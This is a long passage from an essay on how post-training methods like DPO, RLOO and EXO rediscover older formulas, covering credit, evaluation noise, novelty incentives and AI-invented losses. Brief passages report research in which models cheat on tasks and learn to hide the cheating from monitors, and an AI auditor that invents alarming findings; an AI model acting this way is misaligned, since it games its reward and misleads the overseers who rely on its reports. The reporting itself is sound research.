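A new method can also look better because its baseline is worse than it should be, as in the flow-network experiment that gave REINFORCE the wrong reward. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found a more general problem in research on mathematical reasoning.

One study evaluated nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each. The 2024 edition of AIME, a popular competition benchmark, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed used to generate answers moved scores on small benchmarks by 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Yet published evaluations used from 1 to 64 attempts per problem, with different sampling settings.

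Several research groups had applied reinforcement learning to the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and reported gains on AIME. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested these models under one procedure, many scored well below their published results. The improvements were within the original model's random variation, so the published comparisons could not distinguish them from noise. As with Li's study, this doesn't prove that the gains were zero.

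The audit's results are consistent with reinforcement learning improving reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found larger gains when training started from a base model than when it started from a model already trained on another model's reasoning. Khatri and colleagues later trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its accuracy kept rising along the curve they had predicted from the first half of the run.

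Research on image generation produced a similar result. Generative adversarial networks train an image generator against a second network that tries to tell the generator's images from real ones, and researchers had proposed many variants of the loss. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Mario Lucic and colleagues found that most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. Li compares his own result to theirs, but the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues is the closer parallel because it tuned every method. If ASFT with a tuned $\beta$ and ASFT with $\beta=1$ had been given different names, the 43-point gap between them would have looked like a major advance by a new method.

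## Was the earlier work cited, and why was it overlooked?

A missing citation is weak evidence that researchers didn't know about the earlier work, and reference lists contain mistakes. For example, the DPO paper's list includes the GPT-3 paper twice. Still, the lists show which connections a reader could have learned about from a paper.

### Whom the DPO paper credits

Rafailov and colleagues cite four papers for the tilted policy. Two are about control: Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper on reward-weighted regression and the 2019 paper on advantage-weighted regression. The other two are about language models. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with distribution matching in 2022, and Dongyoung Go and colleagues aligned models by minimizing divergences in 2023.

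This credit is real but selective. The DPO paper cites Ziegler and colleagues for the RLHF procedure but not for the formula, which Ziegler's team had written down in 2019. It doesn't cite Ziebart or Todorov, although members of the DPO group did cite Ziebart for the formula in 2024. The paper does cite Levine's tutorial on control as inference, but in a later discussion of why PPO can be unstable.

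The author contributions statement at the end of the DPO paper suggests why weighted regression came first. Archit Sharma started the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO and wrote an early analysis connecting it with DPO. Rafailov proposed using language models as reward models and derived the DPO loss. The group probably credited the version of the formula it had been working with.

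Rafailov and colleagues cite neither Cao and colleagues' general solution for the reward nor RankNet's logistic loss. They do cite an older source for the preference model behind that loss, Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. They also discuss dueling bandits and earlier reinforcement learning from preferences, so they did look at neighboring fields.

### Full credit, faint credit and none

Ahmadian and colleagues credit their main predecessor most clearly, naming Kool, van Hoof and Welling as the source of the leave-one-out estimator and claiming only to show that it suits RLHF. Among later writers, Lambert lists Kool and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, in his textbook's bibliography, and Spangher and colleagues cite it when they mention RLOO.

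Ahmadian and colleagues also trace RAFT and ReST to earlier language research. They write that combining rewards with supervised training was already known as "bandit-to-supervised conversion", and cite two papers from 2018. Julia Kreutzer, the lead author of one of those papers, also coauthored the RLOO paper, which may be why the older name appears there.

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives less credit to earlier work. Its method, EXO, draws several responses from the reference policy and computes two probability distributions over them, one from the trained policy's log-ratios and one from the rewards. It then minimizes the KL divergence from the first to the second. The method uses the identity that links the KL-regularized objective to the policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy.

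Ji and colleagues list this "underexplored equivalence" as their first contribution. But the identity is a step in the DPO paper's appendix, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley had already based their Bayesian argument on it. Ji and colleagues cite that argument near the end of their paper. There they say that earlier researchers used the identity only for analysis, and they claim to be the first to derive a practical way to optimize it.

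That claim is too broad. RLHF with a KL penalty already optimizes the same quantity, and Ji and colleagues prove that EXO's gradient approaches the RLHF gradient as the number of samples grows. Their contribution is a particular way to estimate that gradient from the reference policy's samples. They also do not cite the 2023 paper by Go and colleagues, who had trained language models by minimizing divergences from a target distribution. The DPO paper does credit that work.

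The clearest omission is Trust-PCL, which the paper on relative trajectory balance does not cite. Venkatraman and colleagues are otherwise generous with credit. They note that other researchers had used a more general form of the objective to train language models, and they describe a method from molecular simulation as "effectively equivalent" to theirs. Both of those methods come from flow-network research, while Trust-PCL comes from reinforcement learning.

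Someone on the team may still have known about the connection, since Bengio also worked on the 2024 proof about path consistency learning. Venkatraman and colleagues don't cite that proof either, even in a revised version that includes a reference from 2025.

The table shows the results of the same check for nine papers. The sample is small and was chosen by hand from papers with a known close predecessor, so it can't show how common omissions are in the field.

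| Paper | Close predecessor | Cited? | How the paper treats the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression, for the optimum | Yes | Stated |
| DPO | Cao and colleagues, for solving for the reward | No | Absent |
| RLOO | Kool and colleagues | Yes | Stated |
| EXO | Korbak, Perez and Buckley | Yes | Stated late, with novelty overstated |
| Relative trajectory balance | Trust-PCL | No | Absent |
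| SPPO | Freund and Schapire | Yes | Stated |
| LiPO | ListMLE and LambdaRank | Yes | Stated |
| Coherent soft imitation learning | Cao and colleagues | Yes | Stated |
| MaxRL | Davis and Recht | Yes | Stated, but described as looser than it is |
| Success conditioning | Reward-weighted regression | Yes | Grouped with exponential weights, so the equivalence is missed |

Eight of the nine papers cite at least one close predecessor, but three of those eight would still give a reader the wrong idea of how much was new. Counting missing references would not reveal this problem.

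Researchers may also name a real ancestor that isn't the closest one. DeepSeek introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO, which is correct, but its group baseline is much closer to the leave-one-out estimator. ReST's inventors said they were inspired by growing-batch reinforcement learning, in which an agent alternates between collecting a batch of data and training on it. ReST's schedule comes from that approach, but its weighted loss is that of reward-weighted regression. The Kimi K1.5 team, by contrast, called its algorithm a variant of online policy mirror descent, and REBEL's inventors showed that the natural policy gradient can be seen as a version of their method.

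### How attributions drift

Credit can also change when other researchers summarize a method. Ji and colleagues use EXO to mean "efficient exact optimization". Spangher and colleagues expand it as "Exact Preference Optimization". Li's table of DPO variants lists its main modification as "Exponentiated gradient", a phrase that does not appear in the main text of the EXO paper.

Li's description is partly right, because EXO aims at the tilted policy, which is exactly what one exponentiated-gradient step from the reference policy produces. But EXO updates the network's parameters by ordinary gradient training, and DPO, which the same table describes differently, aims at the same policy. Someone who relied on the table would wrongly conclude that EXO has a connection to Kivinen and Warmuth's 1997 algorithm that DPO lacks.

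Spangher and colleagues also describe path consistency learning as coming "from GFlowNet literature". They cite Nachum's 2017 paper and the 2021 paper that introduced flow networks in the same entry, so the dates show that this is wrong. The mistake is understandable, because flow-network researchers have recently written about path consistency learning as equivalent to their own losses, and a newcomer could well encounter it there first.

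The same benchmark contains other errors unrelated to equivalences. It cites the 2024 paper on direct reward optimization as the source of ROUGE, a 2004 measure of overlap between a summary and a reference text. In one place it expands DPO as "Direct Policy Optimization". These errors don't affect the measured win rates, but people often use benchmarks and surveys to learn about a field, and may copy the citations along with the results.

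### Rediscovery before language models

Reinforcement-learning researchers were rediscovering one another's results well before they worked on language models. In 2013, Alexander Zimin and Gergely Neu showed that relative entropy policy search is a form of mirror descent. According to Neu and colleagues, William Montgomery and Sergey Levine "rediscovered" the connection in 2016. Neu was claiming priority for his own work, but his paper with Zimin was published first.

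A footnote in the 2017 paper suggests why the earlier result may have been overlooked. Zimin and Neu had mostly called mirror descent the "proximal point algorithm", following optimization papers from the 1970s, so a search for "mirror descent" might not have found their paper.

Neu and colleagues report that in 2014 another group independently proved guarantees for mirror descent similar to the 2013 result. They also cite six papers from 1996 to 2016 with similar derivations of the equations that define soft values, and they extend those derivations to agents that maximize long-run average reward. The six papers deal with different settings and purposes, so each group had some reason to repeat the work. A reader who found only one of the papers could think the equations were new.

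Researchers may have overlooked the match between TRPO and MDP-E partly because the MDP-E paper, which Kakade coauthored, appeared in an operations research journal, while TRPO appeared at a machine-learning conference.

### One quantity, many names

Researchers in these fields worked on different problems. Control engineers wanted to steer a system while minimizing a penalty, while online-learning theorists wanted guarantees against an unpredictable sequence of losses. Roboticists needed to improve a policy from a limited number of trials. Flow-network researchers wanted varied samples from a distribution, and language researchers wanted responses that people would prefer. The same exponential formula can be used to solve all of these problems, but it appears as an optimal controller in one paper and a posterior distribution in another. Someone looking for a better way to train a chatbot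 has little reason to search for either term.

Inconsistent notation makes the connections harder to see. Rafailov and colleagues divide the reward by $\beta$ in the exponent, but Venkatraman and colleagues multiply by $\beta$ when they discuss image models. With $\beta=0.1$ in both formulas, the exponents differ by a factor of 100. In the running example, the first formula multiplies the odds of response C over response B by about 22,000, and the second by 1.1. Neu and colleagues use $\eta$ for the multiplier, while Deleu and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the divisor and write the reward as a negative energy.

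The normalizing sum $Z(x)$ has especially many names. The table gives its value, or that of the related quantity, in the running example at $\beta=1$.

| Field | Name | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization | Partition function | $Z$ | 2.154 |
| Optimal control | Path integral | $Z$ | 2.154 |
| Flow networks | Total flow | $Z$ | 2.154 |
| Bayesian statistics | Log evidence | $\log Z$ | 0.767 |
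| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | Soft value | $\beta\log Z$ | 0.767 |
| Statistical physics | Free energy | $-\beta\log Z$ | −0.767 |

Someone who knows that these terms refer to the same thing can translate between them in one line of algebra. Deleu and colleagues' proof about Trust-PCL is mainly such a translation. Without one, mistakes are easy to make, such as the flow-network comparison's use of the wrong kind of "reward" for REINFORCE.

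### Are researchers citing less old work?

Language researchers may also have overlooked the earlier work because they rarely read older papers. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Janvijay Singh and colleagues examined about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62% of the works these papers cited had appeared in the previous five years, and about 17% were more than ten years old. The median age of cited work rose from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall.

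In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024), Hoa Nguyen and Steffen Eger questioned the diagnosis. They studied about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. In the AI fields, the average age of cited work fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022, and natural language processing was not unusual among them. They attributed the fall to how quickly these fields produce new work.

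If researchers chose their references at random from everything published so far, and the literature doubled every 3.6 years, about 62% of their references would be at most five years old and 14% would be more than ten years old. Singh and colleagues measured similar percentages. Those percentages alone can't establish a preference for recent work, because growth in the literature could also produce them.

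In *Citation Amnesia* (2024), Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues studied the age of citations across 20 fields and about 240 million papers. Citation age fell most in natural language processing, to 12.8% below its earlier peak, and in machine learning, to 5.5% below. The decline remained after they controlled for the growing number of papers, so they concluded that growth did not explain it. Both later studies found that citations have become more recent, and not only in language research, but they differ on whether growth is the reason.

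The age of the missing work played only a limited role in the two omissions in the audit. In the DPO paper, 34 of the 51 references (67%) date from 2018 or later, and seven (14%) date from 2012 or earlier, which is close to the average for the field. These counts are approximate because the list dates Luce's 1959 book to a 2012 reprint. The paper cites work from 1952 and 1992 but omits Cao's 2021 result, so age can't explain that omission. Venkatraman and colleagues rely much more on recent work, with 79 of 91 references (87%) from 2019 or later. Age may have contributed to their omission of a 2017 paper, but in both cases the missing work came from a different line of research.

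### Merton's multiples and Stigler's law

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, so these repetitions would not have surprised him. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. In his view, once the necessary ideas and tools are widely available, someone will combine them, and often more than one person will.

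The May 2023 papers by the DPO team, by Hejna and Sadigh, and by Watson, Huang and Heess partly fit this pattern, but the first two groups were not fully independent, since both worked at Stanford and Ermon's earlier work connected them. The 2013 and 2014 proofs about mirror descent are a clearer example, since Neu and colleagues describe them as independent.

In 1980, the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed the law that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. The Bradley-Terry model is an example, because Zermelo published it first. The law applies only loosely to post-training methods, since most have acronyms instead of people's names. A later paper can also make a method popular without its inventors losing the credit, as happened with RLOO.

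Merton described two other habits that fit some of the cases better. One is *obliteration by incorporation*, in which a result becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. This may be happening to the tilted policy, which researchers now often derive in a few lines as background. The other is crediting an idea to the place where one read it, which would explain why people credit path consistency learning to the flow-network literature.

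Relative trajectory balance is harder to classify. The paper shows no evident knowledge of Trust-PCL, so it meets the definition of a rediscovery, but Bengio contributed to the 2024 proof, so it is unclear how independent the rediscovery was.

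## What do researchers gain from presenting a method as new?

Unfamiliar vocabulary can keep researchers from finding an older method they would gladly have cited, and incentives may also discourage them from searching thoroughly. Critics of machine-learning publishing argue that reviewers reward novelty, which encourages researchers to present a method rather than an observation about existing methods. They also argue that a named method is easier to cite, that a benchmark gain over a weak baseline is enough to support it, and that the pace of publication leaves little time to search older literature. These pressures could produce a steady supply of renamed methods without anyone being dishonest, but the evidence for some of these claims is much better than for others.

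### What reviewers reward

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) wrote in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that peer review in the field "places a premium on technical novelty". They thought this pushed authors toward complicated models and unnecessary mathematics, although many real advances come from careful tuning or from applying an existing method to a new problem. Lipton recalled that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations because reviewers tend to find them convincing. Lipton and Steinhardt describe their account of the causes as speculation.

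Data from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, come closest to measuring this gain. In 2022 and 2023, its reviewers rated each paper's "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance". In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) selected the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each scale from those on which the reviewers agreed. The ratings matched the conference's decisions, with high-rated papers accepted and low-rated papers rejected, for 93.5% of the technical sample and 97% of the empirical sample.

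These figures describe extreme cases, and they don't show that novelty caused the acceptances. The questions combined novelty with significance, and a reviewer who likes a paper may rate everything about it highly. Liu and Zhai conclude that the ratings can't be separated from a paper's overall quality. One of their experiments suggests that prior work may matter little to an impression of novelty. They had a language model rate each paper using its abstract and information about related papers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' technical ratings, and 0.68 when they replaced the related-paper information with that of a random other paper. Human reviewers might also respond to a paper's presentation, but this experiment didn't test them.

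*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examines reviews of 182 ICLR submissions and finds that some reviewers compare authors' claims with the earlier papers. The sample includes only submissions whose reviews discussed novelty at length, so it can't show how common such checking is.

Official instructions allow more room for old methods than the critics suggest. NeurIPS (2026) tells its reviewers that originality doesn't require an entirely new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". It also asks reviewers who object to a lack of novelty to provide references. This request protects authors from lazy rejections, but a reviewer who only suspects a rediscovery then has to find the earlier paper, perhaps in a field with different terminology.

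Other reviewer instructions are less favorable to papers without a new method. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has reviewers score novelty separately and gives empirical results "similar to baselines" as an example of an insignificant contribution. Researchers who show that two methods are the same should expect such results, and would have to persuade reviewers that the theoretical insight is enough. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) uses an AI reviewer whose developers distilled its guidelines from the instructions of five venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. These guidelines make novelty the most important criterion and allow at most 4 points out of 10 if a substantially similar method exists. They are stricter than NeurIPS's own wording. The difference suggests that researchers may think novelty counts for more than the conferences intend.

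### Names, baselines and speed

It is plausible that a name by itself brings citations, but the evidence here doesn't measure that effect. Lipton and Steinhardt give an example of a popular paper becoming closely associated with an existing term. Statisticians use "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that doesn't alter the relation between inputs and labels. The 2015 paper that introduced batch normalization, a technique for training deep networks, used the term more loosely. By 2018, that paper was Google Scholar's first result for "covariate shift", ahead of the literature that had defined it.

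Davis and Recht refused to coin an acronym for their general procedure. For the many existing variants, they cite references 8 to 621, although their bibliography has only seven entries. A few months later, other researchers named one of the objectives in their note MaxRL. Anyone who wants to use that objective now has a convenient name for it, which points to the later paper. But that paper also supplied the experiments, while Davis and Recht offered no recommendations, so the name may not deserve much of the credit.

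The problem of weak baselines is better documented, as the comparisons of tuned methods showed, but researchers have little incentive to correct them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a researcher who found that a new optimizer had beaten a badly tuned competitor. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the research community wouldn't value a paper about it. They also mention a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples that had 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized. The critique appeared in a less prominent venue and concerned only one paper, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods with findings, but it gives some idea of the recognition a researcher can expect for a correction.

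Schaeffer and colleagues cite a count of more than 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier, and reviewers have only a few weeks. No one seems to have measured how long authors spend looking for earlier versions of their methods. More time might not help much if they search under the wrong terms.

A prize committee can miss a possible rediscovery. In 2023 ICML gave an outstanding-paper award to D-Adaptation, a method that sets the learning rate automatically. Francesco Orabona argued that its core contribution was eight years old and that similar algorithms already had stronger guarantees. Orabona also coauthored the paper by Schaeffer's group, which reports his argument without the other side's reply.

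### A place for corrections

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the big conferences create a "refutations and critiques" track. Reviewers would judge a critique by its rigor and importance, the criticized authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The track would be of limited use for rediscoveries because it would exclude submissions that only challenge attribution. A paper showing that a loss from 2024 matches one from 2017 would probably not qualify. The paper on relative trajectory balance and Trust-PCL might, because it also overturned an experimental claim.

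The proposal appeared in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025. The 2026 reviewing guidelines list five types of contribution, and none is for refutations. The nearest is "Negative Results", which requires a result to be surprising and to contradict a widely held view. A paper showing that a famous method doesn't work would fit that category, but one showing that an obscure method is older than its authors thought would fit poorly.

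The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* also invites reproducibility studies. NeurIPS is featuring 64 of the journal's papers at its 2026 conference, though it is unclear from that total how many of them check earlier work. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest a reform that needs no new track, in which reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a *worse* job. Suppose one paper reports a simple idea that works and two that failed, while another gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without testing them separately. The second looks more inventive, even though the first contains more information.

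### The case for new names

Names are also useful. "Dr. GRPO" is easier to discuss than "GRPO without division by response length or standard deviation", even for someone who knows that the method is nearly RLOO. Programmers need names too. TRL, a widely used post-training library from Hugging Face, has a setting that selects the loss for DPO training. The original loss is called "sigmoid" and the SLiC version "hinge", after the mathematical functions, while others have acronyms such as "ipo". So a name can show where a method came from, at least when the method is simple enough.

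Adapting an old equation to a large model can also be most of the work. Applying Trust-PCL's loss to diffusion models required new ways to save memory and find good samples. Lipton and Steinhardt raise a similar objection to their own standards. They point to the 2012 paper that brought deep learning to prominence in image recognition, which introduced several techniques without testing them separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the results were so important and the experiments so expensive that waiting for those tests might have harmed the field more than it helped.

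Independent discovery is another innocent explanation, and three papers from 2024 are a good test of it. Shicong Cen and colleagues posted a method called VPO on May 29, the same day that Shenao Zhang and colleagues posted SELM. Tengyang Xie and colleagues posted XPO on May 31. All three groups wanted DPO to explore when it collects new comparisons during training, instead of sampling only responses that already look good.

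Their shared idea is optimism. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, the learner should favor one that promises a high value for the best policy. For DPO, this means subtracting a multiple of the soft value, $\alpha\beta\log Z$, from the loss. Comparisons don't determine a reward's overall level, so we also have to fix that level, for instance by setting the reference policy's average reward to zero. Since $r=\beta\,(h_\pi+\log Z)$, averaging over the reference policy's responses gives

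$$\beta\log Z=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[h_\pi(y)\big]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

In the running example, the adjusted rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the soft value is 0.27. The intractable sum has disappeared, and what remains is a simple addition to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

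The new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy usually gives, which leaves more probability for responses that nobody has compared yet. The three methods all use this term or a close variant. They differ mainly in which responses they average over and in what their papers prove or test.

The groups almost certainly reached the idea separately, since two days is far too short to copy such a paper. But two of the teams included Microsoft researchers, and all three started from DPO and an established theory of exploration. P. R. Kumar and A. Becker had already biased maximum-likelihood estimates toward models with a high optimal value in a 1982 paper on adaptive control. Once DPO had made the soft value easy to express, combining DPO with that theory was an obvious next step for people who knew it. No one did anything wrong, but readers now have to learn three acronyms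 for what is largely one change to DPO.

### Losses found by search

Since 2024, researchers have also been able to have a language model invent losses. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the code and scores of several known preference losses. GPT-4 proposed a new loss, and an automated system trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it and returned the model's score to GPT-4 for the next attempt. After about 100 losses, the researchers listed the seven best, each with its own name and acronym.

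The search used MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10. The table also shows results from two tests not used in the search. One is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, and the other is how often a judge preferred the model's summaries to human ones.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.89 | 11.2% | 88.3% |
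| SLiC | 7.88 | 10.7% | 83.0% |
| DBAQL | 7.98 | 10.7% | 84.7% |
| PADLL | 7.94 | 14.1% | 88.5% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 13.2% | 87.6% |

DBAQL scored highest in the search but slightly below DPO on both other tests, as one would expect if its high score was partly luck. On MT-Bench, it scored 0.09 points higher than DPO. The officially released model from the same DPO recipe scored 0.08 points below the researchers' own DPO model, so two models trained with the same loss differed by almost as much. On AlpacaEval 2, DiscoPOP scored 2 points higher than DPO, with a standard error of about 1 on each score.

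PADLL, short for "performance adaptive decay logistic loss", is DPO's loss multiplied by 0.9, then halved for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Few people would call it a new algorithm without the name.

DiscoPOP is stranger. It blends DPO's logistic loss with the exponential loss, which RankBoost had used for ranking in 2003, and the balance depends on the margin $m$:

$$(1-s)\,\log(1+e^{-m})+s\,e^{-m},\qquad s=\sigma(m/0.05)$$

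Every margin is zero at the start of training. DPO's loss has a slope of −0.5 at that point, so training widens the margin. DiscoPOP's has a slope of about +0.78, so gradient training on a single pair would first make the preferred response *less* likely relative to the other and settle at a margin of about −0.12. In real training, noise and the influence of other pairs presumably push most margins past the hump in the loss. Lu and colleagues noticed this odd shape and suggested that it might help. They also suspected that it was why one model, trained with a very small $\beta$ to write positive film reviews, got stuck writing mostly negative ones. The ingredients are old, but no theory of preferences would have led anyone to combine them this way, so automated search can produce more than a relabeled formula.

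*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches a more traditional space, the set of mirror maps, which determine the distance used in mirror descent. It learns a map on simulated robot tasks and transfers the resulting loss to language models. Negative entropy is one such map, so the relation to older methods is clear from the start.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) let newer language models rewrite the entire learning rule for small control tasks. To encourage originality, they banned several standard components, including value estimates that learn from their own predictions. The two best algorithms did much better than PPO at making a simulated swimmer move and much worse at making a two-legged robot walk. Even with the ban, the researchers describe the results as new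 combinations of existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally new ones.

Writing down a new loss now takes almost no effort, but testing one still takes a lot of compute. The evolutionary search trained every candidate 25 times. Each generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a run of ten generations used about 1,200 GPU-hours. If researchers test less to save compute, they can produce named variants much faster than anyone can check whether they differ from DPO.

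### AI-written proposals and the search for predecessors

Language models can also propose whole research projects that already exist. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them as new proposals, and the other 14 were showcase examples published by earlier projects. The experts found seven documents whose methods matched existing work step by step and five that borrowed heavily from it, and the original authors confirmed all twelve. These twelve make up 24% of the sample, and the share rises to 36% if it includes the cases that nobody could confirm.

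One proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the published paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix". Expert reviewers in an earlier study had missed the match, probably because no one had asked them to look for it.

With a sample of only 50, the confirmed rate of 24% could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 14% to 37%. Telling experts to presume plagiarism may also have encouraged them to find it, and source authors sharply lowered the score in four cases. Most importantly, the study has no human-written proposals for comparison. Human researchers have often rediscovered methods in this field too, so the 24% rate doesn't show that AI does it more often than they do. The model is also more than two years old.

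Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether AI could catch such copying, using 480 proposals that GPT-4o had paraphrased from known papers. The difficulty was mostly in finding the source paper. When a model was given the proposal and its source side by side, it identified the match about 89% of the time. When it had to find the source through an academic search engine, the success rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o.

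Later tools do better under favorable conditions. Liu and Zhai planted copied material in collections of one to two thousand papers, and the OpenNovelty system found every exact duplicate, nearly every paraphrase and about three quarters of the cases where a paper's claims were scattered across several others. It flagged none of the 99 untouched papers. But the real literature is far larger, and real predecessors are less obvious. Liu and Zhai also collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had named an earlier paper to dispute a submission's novelty. On the three simpler metrics they could test this way, adding the earlier paper to the collection lowered the submission's novelty score in only about a quarter of cases.

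Current models disagree about what counts as new. For *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched for predecessors of 415 proposed experiments. Claude judged 28 to be close variants of existing work, while GPT judged 115 to be close variants and two more to be equivalent. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a search can't establish that a method is new, but it can be worth running because if it finds a possible predecessor from 1997 or 2017, a researcher can often check the algebra in an afternoon.

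## What does the pattern say about progress in alignment?

People could draw at least three conclusions from the overlap between new post-training methods and old ones. The most pessimistic is that research on methods has stalled and new names hide the lack of progress. A more optimistic conclusion is that the field is maturing, and that separate communities keep arriving at the same few formulas because those formulas are right. A third is that the formula perhaps never limited progress, because data, reward quality and the scale of training determine how good a model becomes. These views lead to different predictions, so the evidence can partly distinguish between them.

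### Stalled, maturing or beside the point

The best argument for stagnation is that if the choice of loss still offered large gains, researchers should have found them by now. They have published dozens of losses since 2022, and language models now propose more. If this argument is right, new variants won't beat a well-tuned old method. Li comes closest to this view, concluding that changing the loss gains about one point. The tuned comparisons mostly support this, at least for pairwise preference losses.

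The prediction does worse elsewhere. On ImageNet, MaxRL learned well, while REINFORCE barely learned with the same number of samples. Some new methods also change something other than how much each response counts. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAFT. When a monitor catches the model cheating on a task, GRAFT confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Penalizing the cheating instead can teach a model to hide it. In the paper's experiments, deleting the parameters also prevented cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, but GRAFT is a real change of method. It is adapted from an earlier technique called gradient routing, which the paper credits.

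If the field is maturing, researchers should be able to apply results from one method to another, and duplicate methods should become rarer as textbooks cover the ideas they share. Some results do carry over. For example, a convergence guarantee for a 2009 algorithm also applies to TRPO. The evidence that duplicates are becoming rarer is weaker, since three groups posted nearly the same change to DPO within three days in 2024.

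The agreement between fields is also weaker evidence than it looks. Control engineers, statisticians and language researchers all arrived at the tilted policy because it is the only optimum of the KL-regularized objective, so anyone who solves the objective correctly gets it. Unlike matching measurements of a physical constant from unrelated experiments, their agreement is not independent confirmation that the objective describes what people want from a language model.

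In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, or "doing more-or-less the same thing at ever-larger scales". That history is about pretraining, but applied to post-training, the same emphasis on scale implies that changing the data or the reward should matter more than changing the loss.

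Two recent projects fit this prediction. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and added models with no hidden bad behavior. With these changes, the auditor scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms.

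The second project used reinforcement learning to instill good behavior directly. OpenAI reported that training models on realistic scenarios targeting traits such as honesty improved their results on dozens of alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model with 100 steps of GRPO. The gains were much weaker on two other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve. They did not vary the loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the data or the algorithm matters more, but it shows that a good result with GRPO may not transfer to another model.

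In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Such increases were practical while the starting amounts were small, but he expects them to become impractical soon. Algorithms that learn more from each sample would then become more valuable.

### Better optimization and better alignment

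All three views are about how well training works, not whether it makes models do what people want. The theorems about tilted policies and gradients hold for any reward, including a wrong one.

Let $u(y)$ be the real value of response $y$ to people, which may differ from its reward. A small exponentiated-gradient step multiplies each response's probability by about $1+\eta\,(r-\bar r)$, so the average value changes by

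$$\Delta\,\mathbb E[u]\approx\eta\,\mathbb E\big[(r-\bar r)\,u\big]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,u)$$

Optimizing harder helps only while reward and value are positively correlated among the responses the model currently gives. Suppose that in the running example only response B is useful and the reward model overrates C. The table shows the tilted policy for different strengths of the KL penalty.

| Penalty β | Expected reward | Chance of the useful response |
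|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 36% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 1.94 | 5% |

The covariance is positive at first because both B and C beat A. It becomes negative once the expected reward passes B's reward of 1, because further training then moves probability from B to C. A more efficient optimizer would only reach the bottom row sooner.

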